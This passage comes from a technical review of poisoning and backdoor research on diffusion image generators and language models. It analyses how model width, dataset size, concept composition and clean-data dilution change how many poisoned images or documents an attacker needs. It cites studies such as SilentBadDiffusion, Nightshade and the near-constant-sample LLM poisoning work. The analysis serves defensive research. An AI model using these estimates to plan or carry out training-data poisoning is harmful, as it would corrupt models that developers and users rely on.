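Whether the wider network is more likely to copy its training images depends on when the developer stops training. In this experiment, after 500,000 steps on 2,048 images, the network of width 64 is copying and the one of width 16 is not. If the developer instead stops each network as soon as it produces good images, both stop at about 15% of the time they would need to start copying, because greater width shortens both times by the same proportion.

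The backdoor studies mostly trained every model for a fixed number of passes, a setting in which the law predicts that larger models favour the attacker. The hidden-logo experiment is weak evidence against applying the law to poisoned data, because its largest model, FLUX, was not the first to produce the logo on either dataset.

### Why the training set delays copying but width is harder to explain

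A perfect denoiser's function has a smooth part and a jagged part. The smooth part reflects what faces have in common and is nearly the same for any large sample of faces. The jagged part pulls the output towards individual training images when little noise is left. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first, so they learn to generate good faces before they memorise the particular faces in the training set.

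Bonnaire and colleagues worked this out exactly for a simplified network that has $p$ fixed random features and trains only its last layer, on random data with $d$ dimensions. Training such a network splits into independent directions. The error in each direction shrinks like $e^{-\lambda\tau}$, so learning it takes a time of about $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ measures how strongly the training data constrain that direction. When $p$ is much larger than $n$, the directions that matter fall into two groups. One group has large values of $\lambda$ that don't depend on $n$, and the network learns the general shape of the data through it. The other group has small values and encodes the individual examples. In the units of their calculation, copying begins at about

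$$\tau_{\text{mem}} \approx \frac{p/d}{\Delta_t\,\lambda_{\min}}, \qquad \lambda_{\min} \approx v_t^2\,\frac{p}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \tau_{\text{mem}} \approx \frac{n}{d\,\Delta_t\, v_t^2}$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest value in the second group, and $\Delta_t$ and $v_t$ depend only on the noise level and the type of network. The time grows in proportion to $n$, as in the experiments.

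But $p$ cancels out, so this calculation doesn't explain the $1/W$ part of the law, which comes from observations at three widths. The simplest explanation is that each training step changes the output of a wider network more, which would speed up both stages by the same factor. If so, lowering the learning rate for a larger model could remove some or all of the effect. Bonnaire and colleagues write that establishing the full dependence on size would take many more model sizes.

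Another experiment tested whether larger training sets delay copying only because the model sees each image less often. Every training step used the whole training set, so the model saw each image once per step regardless of the set's size. Copying still began later with larger sets. Whether a model has memorised a poisoned image therefore depends on the rest of the training set as well as on how many times the model has seen that image.

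### Larger models and a scaling law

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, tested the same relationships with larger models and with Adam, the training algorithm most developers use. Bonnaire and colleagues had mainly used a simpler algorithm. Marion and Wu trained five U-Nets with 3 to 201 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images with class labels. They treated memorisation as starting when the loss on held-out images began to diverge from the training loss. They counted copies with SSCD, the detector from the SilentBadDiffusion study, but used a stricter threshold of 0.6.

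Larger models began to memorise sooner. Memorisation began later in proportion to the number of training images, and copying then increased more slowly on larger sets. Marion and Wu plot the effect of model size without fitting a formula to it, so their results confirm the direction of the width effect but not the exact $1/W$ relationship.

In their experiments, larger models drew better pictures before memorisation began, and they also memorised more quickly. More training images improved the pictures too, but delayed memorisation. Smaller batches improved the pictures without changing how many image views the model needed before it began to memorise. Whether a stronger model memorises more quickly therefore depends on what made it stronger. If backdoors follow the same pattern, the 2024 claim could hold for models that improved through added parameters but fail for those that improved through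 more data.

In *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (October 2026), Pai, Stančević and colleagues added a formula for how model size and dataset size combine. They trained U-Nets of four sizes, from 6.7 to 83 million parameters, on 10 to 100,000 ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with no labels or captions. For each combination of model size and dataset size, they trained four models on different random samples of images and estimated how much a generated picture reveals about which model made it. The models are easy to tell apart if they copy their training images, and nearly impossible to tell apart if they have all learned the general distribution.

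This quantity falls sharply around a critical number of training images, $N_c$, which grows with the number of parameters $P$. On ImageNet the fit was

$$N_c(P) \approx 603 \left(\frac{P}{32\text{ million}}\right)^{0.345}$$

Almost all outputs were copies when the training set was very small. About half were copies when it had a quarter of $N_c$ images, and none were when it had just over $N_c$.

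The exponent is small, so size has a weak effect. The largest model had twelve times as many parameters as the smallest, but its critical number was only 2.4 times as high, about 840 images compared with 350. By this formula, doubling the number of images a model can memorise takes about 7.5 times as many parameters. In Pai and colleagues' repeats of the experiment on three other image collections, the exponents imply that doubling takes between four and nine times as many parameters.

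The result agrees with the $n/W$ law better than it first appears to. In these models the number of parameters grows roughly as the cube of the width, so an exponent near one third means that the critical number is roughly proportional to width. All the training runs on up to 6,300 images lasted 10,000 steps. If copying begins at a time proportional to $n/W$ and training always stops at the same step, then the largest training set that the model copies should be proportional to $W$. (Pai and colleagues made their models wider and deeper at the same time, however, so they didn't measure the effect of width alone.)

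To test the formula, they fitted it to only the three smaller model sizes and predicted how the largest would behave with 250,000 images. They correctly predicted no copies, and the FID was within 15% of the predicted value. The extrapolation succeeded, but only to a model with twice as many parameters as the next largest.

Applied to real image generators, the formula would give critical numbers of about 1,900 images for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2,700 for SDXL. These numbers indicate at most the order of magnitude, because they are far outside the tested range and the formula comes from models trained from scratch. The 833 Pokémon pictures in the SilentBadDiffusion experiment are below both numbers, while a pretraining set of a billion images is several hundred thousand times larger than either. If memorisation makes larger models easier to poison, the effect is therefore more likely to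 show up in fine-tuning than in pretraining.

### Do models memorise unusual examples first?

The assumption about backdoors concerns unusual examples, which models may memorise last. Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, mainly on artificial strings of symbols. They generated the strings with a hierarchy of rules, some used often and some rarely, so they knew exactly how typical each string was. Every string appeared only once in the training set of 20,000. The models reproduced strings made of common parts earlier than strings made of rare ones at every model size tested.

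The same happened with 10,000 photographs of faces. The team used labels for 40 attributes, such as baldness, to estimate how typical each face was, and the model copied typical faces earlier in training. The team also compared two denoisers, with 63 and 109 million parameters. Memorisation began later and progressed more slowly in the smaller one. Larger models also began copying the strings sooner, up to a certain capacity.

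If a poisoned image counts as a rare example, its rarity should delay memorisation, and an attacker would need more copies or longer training than the results for whole training sets suggest. However, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues cite several studies of language models in which rare texts were over-represented among the memorised ones.

Poisoned images may also be less rare than they look. They differ from the rest of the training set, but the attacker makes them resemble one another, so fifty different pictures with the same logo contain fifty examples of one feature. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found that models memorise frequent parts well before they reproduce any complete example. Many backdoors need only a part, such as a patch or a logo. A model could therefore learn the backdoor before tests for complete copies detect any memorisation, and the times in the experiments above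 might overestimate how long a model takes to learn poison.

### Poisoned images and what the model copies

Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, studied poisoning and copying together. They added a mark, such as a small black-and-white square, to pictures of various objects and changed the captions to "A photo of a garbage truck". They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the poisoned data for 50 passes, without changing the training code. Like Nightshade, this attack corrupts an ordinary phrase instead of using a secret one. Pan and colleagues call the mark a trigger, but it appears in the output and the user doesn't have to supply it.

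When Pan and colleagues asked the poisoned model for garbage trucks, 54% of the pictures showed the mark with a wrong object, 19% showed it with a garbage truck, and 26% were normal. The mark was in 73% of the pictures, although only 10% of the candidate training images carried it. They call this trigger amplification.

The fair comparison is less dramatic. The attacker had given all the marked pictures the garbage-truck caption, so they made up far more than 10% of the pictures with that caption. If a share $p$ of the images from other classes is poisoned, the marked share under the target caption is

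$$p_t = \frac{p\,N_{\text{other}}}{p\,N_{\text{other}} + N_{\text{target}}}$$

where $N_{\text{target}}$ is the number of clean images in the target class and $N_{\text{other}}$ is the number of images in all other classes. ImageNette, the dataset with the garbage trucks, has ten classes. If they are equally large, $p_t$ is 0.9/1.9, or 47%. The table gives this share next to the results for ImageNette and for Caltech15, which has 15 equal classes:

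| Dataset and poisoning ratio | Marked share under the target caption in training | Outputs with mark and wrong object | Outputs with mark and right object | All outputs with mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, 5% | 31% | 33.8% | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| ImageNette, 10% | 47% | 54.0% | 19.4% | 73.4% |
| Caltech15, 5% | 41% | 52.8% | 37.6% | 90.4% |
| Caltech15, 10% | 58% | 69.6% | 24.4% | 94.0% |

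The model produced the mark more often than expected from the training data, but only by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. On ImageNette, most of the excess came from marked garbage trucks, even though the training set contained none. The model learned the mark as a separate feature and added it to the trucks, rather than reproducing poisoned images. The amplification also increased with the guidance scale.

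The kind of failure changed with the poisoning ratio. At 1%, most of the marked pictures on ImageNette still showed the right object, but from about 5%, most showed a wrong one. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, but they tested only a few ratios, so the change could equally well be gradual. A user who sees a garbage truck with a small square in the corner may not suspect poisoning, so an attack at a low ratio could go unnoticed for longer.

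They also tested whether poisoning increases copying, using a training set with duplicated images and putting the mark either on random images or on the duplicates. Marking the duplicates made the generated images resemble training images much more closely. Among the 200 closest matches, SSCD similarity scores rose considerably from below 0.3. The attack also became slightly more effective. On ImageNette, the share of outputs with the mark rose from 50.2% to 56.1% at a 5% poisoning rate, but by less than one percentage point at 10%.

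The change of caption may explain the increase in copying more simply than the mark does. Poisoning an image also gave it the garbage-truck caption, and the team generated all their Stable Diffusion pictures from that caption, so the poisoned duplicates were paired with the test prompt. Repeating the test with duplicates that have the new caption but no mark would show how much the mark contributes.

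Pan and colleagues didn't compare model sizes. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a small model trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, but with different data for each. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found that models produce common features too often before they start copying, and that this phase lasts longer in smaller models. If trigger amplification has the same cause, smaller models could amplify the mark more than larger ones.

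### A few repeated images among a billion

The memorisation experiments differ from a real attack on a large generator in two further ways. They measure copying of the training set as a whole, whereas poison is a small part of it in which the same content repeats. They also train for many passes over few images. At width 32, the models of Bonnaire and colleagues began to copy after roughly 150,000 passes. Adam needs fewer passes, but the models of Pai and colleagues still made about 2,000 over a training set of critical size. DeepFloyd IF made about eight passes over its 1.2 billion images.

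Carlini and colleagues extracted training images from Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen in 2023, as Pan and colleagues recount, although these numbers alone would imply that a large pretrained generator never copies anything. According to Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues, Carlini's team found duplicated images easier to extract, but duplication didn't account for all of the memorisation. Somepalli and colleagues identified duplicated captions as another factor, according to Pan and colleagues. A model can therefore memorise a few repeated images while generalising on the rest, as the link between memorisation and backdoors requires.

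A rough calculation shows how repetition might change the $n/W$ law. An image with $k$ copies among $n$ has the same weight in the average loss as a single image among $n/k$. If only this weight mattered, the model would begin to copy the image at a time proportional to $n/(kW)$. For a fixed number of training steps, the number of copies the attacker needs and the poisoning ratio would then follow

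$$k \propto \frac{n}{W}, \qquad \frac{k}{n} \propto \frac{1}{W}$$

Suppose a developer triples the number of parameters by making the network 1.7 times as wide, and also doubles the training set. The attacker would need about 15% more copies, but the necessary poisoning ratio would fall by about 42%. None of the experiments above tested this extension of the law. It also treats the poisoned images as exact duplicates, whereas attackers usually vary them, partly because developers remove duplicates.

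The extraction results can't show whether size matters for repeated images either, because Stable Diffusion and Imagen differ in much more than size. A direct test would be fairly easy to run, since Marion and Wu's models already take class labels. Researchers could add an eleventh label that appears only on a few dozen poisoned images, then record when each of the five models first produces the attacker's picture. Repeating this with more clean images and fewer passes would show whether any advantage of the larger models persists under conditions closer to pretraining.

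## Composing concepts and competing with clean data

SilentBadDiffusion spreads the parts of a picture over many training images, so the model has to remember the parts and put them back together. A model that is better at correctly combining several concepts from a prompt in one image might therefore be easier to attack. But stronger models usually train on more data too, and the poisoned images have to compete with the clean ones, which should make an attack harder.

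### Why better composition could help an attacker

Wang and colleagues argue that pretraining already teaches the model to combine concepts, so the poisoned data only has to add the elements of the protected picture. They expect more advanced models to be better at both memorising and combining these elements.

A small improvement in composition could have a large effect. Suppose the trigger prompt lists $m$ elements and the model draws each one correctly with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance that all of them appear is then

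$$P(\text{all elements}) = q^m$$

The two example pictures in the paper have four and six elements. With $m=5$, raising $q$ from 0.61 to 0.80 increases the chance from 8% to 33%, an increase about as large as the difference in CIR between versions 1.1 and 1.4 on Pokémon. The formula exaggerates the effect, because an image may pass the similarity threshold with one element missing. It also doesn't separate composition from memorisation, since a model can fail to draw an element because it never learned it.

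The argument applies only to attacks that need reassembly. VillanDiffusion's single fixed image and BadT2I's corner patch don't require the model to combine several new elements. The hidden-logo attack needs a little composition, because the model has to fit the logo into a scene, but the logo is the only new element.

Stable Diffusion 2.0 is better at composition than 1.5, but the attacks in BackdoorDM succeed less often against it. This doesn't count against the argument, because none of those attacks splits its target into parts.

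### Adding examples of assembled pictures

Wang and colleagues came closest to testing the argument directly in the first version of their paper. They took harmless pictures, split them into elements in the same way as the target, and added the resulting images to the clean data, with three images for each element. The idea was that the model would learn from these examples how separate elements make up a whole picture. They attacked version 1.4 at a 10% poisoning ratio, using the same 20 targets as before:

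| Harmless pictures split up and added | CIR, Pokémon | CIR, Midjourney | FAE, Pokémon | FAE, Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.85% | 47.61% | 51.06 | 35.57 |
| 2 | 60.29% | 60.86% | 43.61 | 34.29 |
| 4 | 64.29% | 70.24% | 35.64 | 31.42 |
| 6 | 66.29% | 67.24% | 31.82 | 30.41 |

The CIR doubled on Pokémon, and most of the increase came from the first two pictures. On Midjourney images it peaked at four pictures, but the 3-point drop at six could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra examples helped more on Pokémon because version 1.4 was less familiar with that kind of picture. With 20 targets, the Pokémon gain is a little over two worst-case standard errors and the Midjourney gain is about one and a half. The comparison is more precise than these standard errors imply because it used the same targets throughout.

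The increase fits the composition argument, but the extra images may also have made the model better at learning from images like the poison, whether or not it became better at assembling the elements. The extra images were made the same way as the poison, by placing one element in newly generated surroundings. The original attack used six poisoned images per element, so if a harmless picture has as many elements as the target, two such pictures add as many images as the poison contains, and six add three times as many.

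The wording of the trigger prompt may matter too. To learn how the elements fit together, the model also has to train on the whole harmless pictures, with captions that list their elements. These captions would closely resemble the trigger prompt, so the model might learn to respond to a long list of phrases without improving at composition in general. A useful control would add the split-up images but leave out the whole pictures. If the CIR rose just as much, composition would not be the cause.

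Even without these problems, the experiment varies the training data and keeps the model fixed. It suggests that weak composition limits the attack on version 1.4, but not that a larger model would compose better. If larger models do compose better, the added examples should help the attack less on them, because they would need less help combining concepts. This could be tested on models of several sizes.

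### Do larger models compose better?

*GenEval* (2023), which introduced the benchmark of the same name, compares the three sizes of DeepFloyd IF. They share a text encoder and trained for similar numbers of steps, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of size. The benchmark has 553 short prompts, such as "a photo of a red bicycle", and an object detector checks four images for each. The detector's results matched human judgements 83% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 88% of the time.

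| Model | Denoiser parameters | Overall | Two objects | Two objects with the right colours | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF, medium | 400 million | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| IF, large | 900 million | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| IF, extra large | 4.3 billion | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 860 million | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 865 million | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
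| SDXL | 2.6 billion | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

Within the IF series, larger models were clearly better at drawing two objects together and at giving each the right colour. They did not get steadily better at placing objects correctly, and *GenEval* suggests that better placement may require different training data or a better text encoder. That could limit how much larger models help SilentBadDiffusion, because a copy needs its elements in roughly the right places.

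Across the two families, model size predicts the score poorly. The smallest IF model outscored Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, which have more than twice as many denoiser parameters. The score rose from 0.43 to 0.50 between versions 1.5 and 2.1 with almost no change in denoiser size, and *GenEval* suggests that the new text encoder was the reason. The largest IF model scored only 0.09 higher than the smallest, with almost eleven times as many parameters.

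Composition can also improve without new parameters. Huang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *T2I-CompBench++*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on generated pictures that matched their prompts well, giving the best matches the most weight. The fine-tuned model consistently outperformed their baselines on prompts about attributes, numbers and relationships. *RAISE* (2026) describes a method that, without extra training, checks each picture against the requirements in the prompt and revises it until it meets them. It scored 0.94 on GenEval, against 0.83 in the comparison the paper reports. Given the trigger prompt, such a system would presumably revise the picture until it contained every listed element, which could make the attack more successful without changing the model's weights.

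There is decent evidence that composition improves with size within one model family, but this may not make the attack easier. Wang and colleagues' results from attacking five versions of Stable Diffusion suggest that composition explains little of the difference in how easy they were to attack.

### The composition scores of the five attacked versions

*GenEval* covers the same five versions, 1.1 to 1.5. Their overall scores were 0.41, 0.44, 0.43, 0.42 and 0.43, with a standard deviation of about 0.01 between random seeds. Only the change from 1.1 to 1.2 was clearly larger than that. Version 1.2 also had the highest scores for drawing two objects (0.41) and for giving them the right colours (0.10).

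Composition alone does not explain how well SilentBadDiffusion works. The low GenEval scores of version 1.1 fit the hypothesis, as does the rise in CIR from 1.1 to 1.2. But version 1.2 composed concepts about as well as the later versions and still had the second-lowest CIR in both scenarios. The largest increase on Pokémon was from 1.2 to 1.3, where the CIR more than doubled while the GenEval score stayed the same or fell slightly.

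By the formula above, $q$ would have to rise from 0.67 in version 1.2 to 0.79 in version 1.3 to explain the Pokémon results for a prompt with five elements. If general composition had improved that much, the score on prompts with two objects should have risen too, but it fell from 0.41 to 0.38.

One defence of the hypothesis is that GenEval is too easy. Its prompts name at most two kinds of object, whereas the attack requires the model to combine several features in a single creature or scene. Other benchmarks have similar limits. *CompAlign* (2025) describes T2I-CompBench++ as testing mostly prompts with up to two entities. *ConceptMix* (2024) also counts colours, styles and relations as concepts. By that count, it puts the limit of the original T2I-CompBench at five concepts, and it tests up to eight. Versions 1.2 and 1.3 could perform equally well on two objects but differ on six features.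 Testing the five unpoisoned versions on long lists of familiar features would settle this.

The versions may also differ in how well they learn the new elements during fine-tuning. GenEval can't detect such a difference because it uses everyday objects that every version has already seen many times. If they do differ in this way, the rise in CIR would come from memorisation or faster learning, and the ability to compose concepts would explain less of it than Wang and colleagues suggest.

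The GenEval scores also weaken the earlier conjecture that blanked captions caused the jump at version 1.3. Blanked captions should improve guidance on harmless prompts too. *GenEval* generated its images with each model's default settings, yet version 1.3 scored no higher than 1.2. The conjecture could hold only if blanked captions help mainly with long prompts.

### How much clean data the poison has to outweigh

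Even when a generator trains on hundreds of millions of images, most of them have nothing to do with the attacker's target. Shan and colleagues measured this in LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned images, and found that more than 92% of the nouns they studied each appear in fewer than 0.04% of the captions. They call this concept sparsity, and argue that an attacker who wants to corrupt "dragon" only has to outweigh the training images of dragons.

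Images with related words count too. Shan and colleagues treated two words as related when the text encoder gives them similar vectors, as it does for "dog" and "puppy". The table shows both frequencies for five words. The last column shows 2% of the number of related images, a proportion taken from the experiment described below.

| Word | Share of captions with the word | Share including related words | Related images in 600 million | 2% of related images |
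|---|---|---|---|---|
| portrait | 0.17% | 3.28% | 19.7 million | 394,000 |
| sculpture | 0.032% | 0.98% | 5.9 million | 118,000 |
| dragon | 0.049% | 0.104% | 624,000 | 12,500 |
| fantasy | 0.040% | 0.047% | 282,000 | 5,600 |
| alien | 0.0087% | 0.012% | 72,000 | 1,400 |

"Sculpture" appears in fewer captions than "dragon" but has more than nine times as many related images. In a test on 15 kinds of object, how well simple mislabelling worked depended more closely on the number of related images than on how often the word appeared.

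Poisoning one concept also damages closely related ones. When Shan and colleagues poisoned a concept in SDXL with 100 images, the attack succeeded 85% of the time on that concept, 76% on the five or so closest concepts, and 5% on distant ones, which is no higher than a clean model's failure rate. If pictures that teach the wrong meaning of "dog" also damage "puppy", correct pictures of puppies can plausibly protect "dog".

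Shan and colleagues measured the competition by training their from-scratch model, LD-CC, with varying amounts of clean data related to the target. The number of Nightshade images needed for a 90% success rate grew linearly with the number of related clean images, and averaged 2% of that number.

A 2% share is surprisingly small. A perfect denoiser would reproduce the mixture in its training data, so with 2 poisoned images for every 100 clean ones, it would draw the wrong object about 2% of the time. If each poisoned image instead counts as much as $w$ clean ones, the success rate with $P$ poisoned and $C$ related clean images is

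$$s = \frac{wP}{wP + C} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad w = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{C}{P}$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $P = 0.02\,C$, each Nightshade image counts as much as 450 clean ones. Each simple mislabelled picture in the earlier LD-CC test counts as much as 15 to 26. These weights overstate what the model learned, because the success rate also counts garbled pictures and many of the related images teach the target word only weakly. But the large gap between the two kinds of poison suggests that how the attacker makes the poison can matter more than a modest change in the amount of clean data.

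### Clean data from earlier training counts for less

The 2% relation does not hold for pretrained models. They had already been trained on an average of 986,000 related images per concept. Two per cent of that is almost 20,000, but 200 Nightshade images were enough for a success rate above 84%.

The attacker apparently didn't have to outweigh all of that earlier training. The 100,000 images on which Shan and colleagues trained the models further probably mattered more. If images related to a concept were as common in that set as in a collection of 600 million, where there are 986,000 of them, the set contained only about 160 for each concept, fewer than the 200 poisoned images.

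Earlier clean training still seems to offer some protection. If only the new data counted, three poisoned images (2% of 160) would be enough, but the attack needed 50 or more in practice. This comparison also stretches the relation at the low end, where a few images may never be enough, however little clean data they compete with. Clean images from pretraining therefore appear to protect the model much less than the same number of clean images in the current training stage.

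A developer who trains a stronger model from scratch on twice as many images of the same kind doubles the clean data for every concept, so the attacker needs twice as many poisoned images. If the developer instead fine-tunes a trained model on a small set of images, the size of the original dataset gives much less protection. If the larger dataset mostly adds new subjects, "dragon" has no more clean images than before, so the attacker needs no more poisoned images for it.

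### Diluting the poison in SilentBadDiffusion

An uncommon trigger phrase should have almost no clean images to compete with, yet extra clean data weakens SilentBadDiffusion too. Wang and colleagues tested this in the published version of their paper with Midjourney targets and clean images from COYO-700M. They used 118 poisoned images for an average target and mixed them with increasing amounts of clean data:

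| Clean images | Poisoning ratio | CIR | Training steps, if the run lasted 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.31% | 25.17% | 32,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.17% | 15.67% | 63,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.39% | 4.62% | 188,000 |
| 60,000 | 0.20% | 1.13% | 376,000 |

The CIR fell by a factor of 22 when the amount of clean data grew twelvefold. Doubling the clean data from 5,000 to 10,000 images lowered the rate by 38%, but doubling it from 30,000 to 60,000 lowered it by 76%. With 20 targets, the individual steps are uncertain, but the total fall of 24 points is about 2.4 worst-case standard errors. Even the lowest rate, 1.13%, may be enough for the attacker Wang and colleagues consider, a copyright owner who needs one incriminating picture for a lawsuit and can try the trigger prompt hundreds of times. But that rate is an average, and a few targets could work fairly often while many never work.

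The dilution has two plausible causes. The trigger prompt uses ordinary phrases, such as "smiling face", so a random web picture of a different smiling face can compete directly with the poison. Clean images can also interfere indirectly, because all the training examples change the same weights. A nonsense trigger word would avoid the direct competition but not the indirect interference.

### Share or count?

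Wang and colleagues also ran the attack with only part of the poison, which makes it possible to compare a similar share at two very different counts:

| Poisoned images | Clean images | Poisoning ratio | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 10,000 | 1.17% | 15.67% |
| 118 | 30,000 | 0.39% | 4.62% |
| 36 | 10,000 | 0.36% | 3.73% |

The share of poisoned images in the training data seems to matter more than the number. The run with 118 poisoned images among 30,000 had a rate much closer to that of the run with 36 among 10,000 than to that of the other run with 118. The run with 36 had fewer than a third as many poisoned images but almost the same share. Tests on language models, however, have found cases where the number matters more.

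Chance could account for some of this pattern. At a CIR of 4%, the worst-case standard error with 20 targets is more than 4 points, so the experiment could miss a difference of several points between the two lowest rates. The two runs with 118 poisoned images differ by 11 points, which is only 1.2 worst-case standard errors if each run had its own random targets. The steady fall in CIR across all four amounts of clean data is stronger evidence that the poisoned images' share of the data matters than this comparison alone.

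The interpretation of this comparison depends on how long each run lasted. If every run had the same number of training steps, the model would have seen poisoned images in proportion to their share of the data, so almost equally often at ratios of 0.39% and 0.36%. Similar success rates would then be unsurprising, and the clean data might have done nothing except take up training time.

If every run instead had the same number of epochs, the model would see each poisoned image equally often, regardless of the amount of clean data. Over 100 epochs, it would see 11,800 poisoned views in the run with 118 poisoned images and 3,600 in the run with 36. The first attack would have had over three times as many poisoned views but about the same success, so the additional clean images must have counteracted the poison.

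The paper's appendix says that each model trained for 100 epochs, which supports the second interpretation, but it doesn't repeat this for the dilution runs. If they also trained for 100 epochs, the run with 60,000 clean images took almost twelve times as many steps as the one with 5,000, and still had a much lower success rate.

Another result also suggests that clean data competes with the attack rather than only slowing it down. In runs with 10,000 clean images, the similarity between the outputs and the target rose during training, then levelled off and fluctuated. If clean data only slowed the attack, the similarity should have kept rising. Bonnaire and colleagues' memorisation experiments are also consistent with competition, because larger training sets delayed copying even when the model saw every image equally often.

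The poisoning ratio can't fully explain the results, though. In the earlier Midjourney experiment on version 1.4, a ratio of 5% gave a CIR of 17.14%, while here a ratio of 2.31% gave 25.17%. The clean images came from different collections, and chance could explain the gap, but the dilution runs also used more poisoned images per target than the few dozen that six per phrase would give. More varied examples of each element may help the model learn it, even when they make up a smaller share of the training data.

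### When parameters, data and capability grow together

One way to put the two mechanisms together is to write the number of poisoned images an attacker needs as

$$k = c\,N_{\text{rel}}$$

where $N_{\text{rel}}$ is the number of clean images that compete with the target and $c$ is the number of poisoned images needed for each of them. For Nightshade on LD-CC, $c$ was about 0.02. Competition from clean data acts through $N_{\text{rel}}$. Better composition would lower $c$ for attacks that need reassembly, and faster memorisation might lower it for other attacks as well.

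The concept "dragon" has 624,000 related images, so at $c = 0.02$ the attacker needs about 12,500 poisoned images. If the next model trains from scratch on four times as much data of the same kind, and its improved abilities cut $c$ in half, the attacker needs about 25,000. That is twice as many images, but half the share of the training data. The attacker would need fewer images than before only if $c$ fell by more than three quarters.

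The prediction changes with the way a model gets stronger:

- **More parameters, same data.** $N_{\text{rel}}$ stays the same. Better composition should make SilentBadDiffusion easier, but it gives no reason to expect a change in attacks with a single fixed target.
- **More data, same parameters.** The attacker needs more poisoned images wherever the new data covers the target. If the extra data also improves composition, part of this protection is lost for attacks that need reassembly.
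- **Better captions.** Detailed captions can improve composition, as Esser and colleagues found. They also name more of what each picture contains, so more clean images compete for each word. Depending on the attack, better captions could therefore help the attacker or the developer.

The existing measurements don't determine which effect is larger. Shan and colleagues measured the 2% relation on only one model, and Wang and colleagues didn't vary the denoiser's size in their dilution test, so neither experiment shows how $c$ changes with size. In the IF series, composition improves with size, but the scores for its three sizes come without poisoning results.

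Measuring $c$ for each size would still not settle whether to use the number of poisoned images or their share of the dataset. The number better reflects the effort of an outsider who has to place every poisoned image at a web address that a developer will visit. An attacker who already supplies a fixed fraction of a dataset, such as the owner of a large image site, would care more about the share.

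## What tests on language models of many sizes found

Several teams have poisoned language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), to find out whether a model's size makes the attack easier. The teams held different things constant, so their results answer different questions. Some measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs, some compared how much the same poisoned dataset changes small and large models, and some tested whether the change survives later clean training.

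### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and repeated every run with three random seeds. The trigger only made the model write gibberish, which is harmless. They measured this effect by the rise in perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

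The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, because the largest model was trained on 22 times as much text.

Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks get easier as models grow, because larger models are trained on larger datasets, which give an outsider more places to put the same 250 documents. Their argument doesn't depend on larger models learning the backdoor from fewer examples.

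The larger models in this design were also trained on more data, but the team trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text as well. At each of these two sizes, the attack worked about equally well across the fourfold range of clean data. Increasing size and data together also made little difference, which suggests that size alone had only a small effect. Souly and colleagues raise another possibility, that extra clean data slightly weakens the attack while extra parameters strengthen it. A small effect would be easy to miss, because the minimum number of poisoned documents needed could lie anywhere between 100 and 250 at each size.

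The rough law from the memorisation experiments can explain why the amount of data drops out. By that law, a model of width $W$ starts to copy an item with $k$ copies among $n$ after a number of steps proportional to $n/(kW)$. In a single pass with batches of constant size, the number of steps is itself proportional to $n$. The model therefore learns the item in time if

$$\frac{n}{kW} \le a\,n \quad\Rightarrow\quad k \ge \frac{1}{aW}$$

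where $a$ is a constant. The size of the dataset cancels out, but width still helps the attacker. If width grows as the cube root of the parameter count, the largest model is 2.8 times as wide as the smallest. Since 250 documents were enough for the smallest, about 90 should have been enough for the largest, yet 100 were not. Size therefore helped the attacker less than this law predicts, if it helped at all.

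Fine-tuning gave a similar result for the number of poisoned examples needed. The team taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. The success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The learning rate had a larger effect, since raising it 16-fold on the smallest dataset cut the number needed from 90 to 20. A comparison of models trained at different learning rates could therefore easily show an effect of model size that was caused by the learning rate.

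*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough check from a second team, though its attack has no trigger. The team trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how much more often each poisoned model preferred the promoted company than a clean model of the same size did. When 0.001% of the data was poisoned, this difference grew from 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest.

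But the larger models also read more text, so the same share gave them more poison. At about 40 tokens per parameter, some pairs of runs had nearly the same number of poisoned tokens at shares that differed tenfold:

| Poisoned tokens, approximately | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 260,000 to 280,000 | 65 million, 0.01%: +9.5 | 709 million, 0.001%: +11.1 |
| 520,000 to 600,000 | 150 million, 0.01%: +16.0 | 1.3 billion, 0.001%: +11.2 |
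| 2.6 to 2.8 million | 65 million, 0.1%: +18.6 | 709 million, 0.01%: +17.6 |
| 5.2 to 6 million | 150 million, 0.1%: +20.1 | 1.3 billion, 0.01%: +18.7 |

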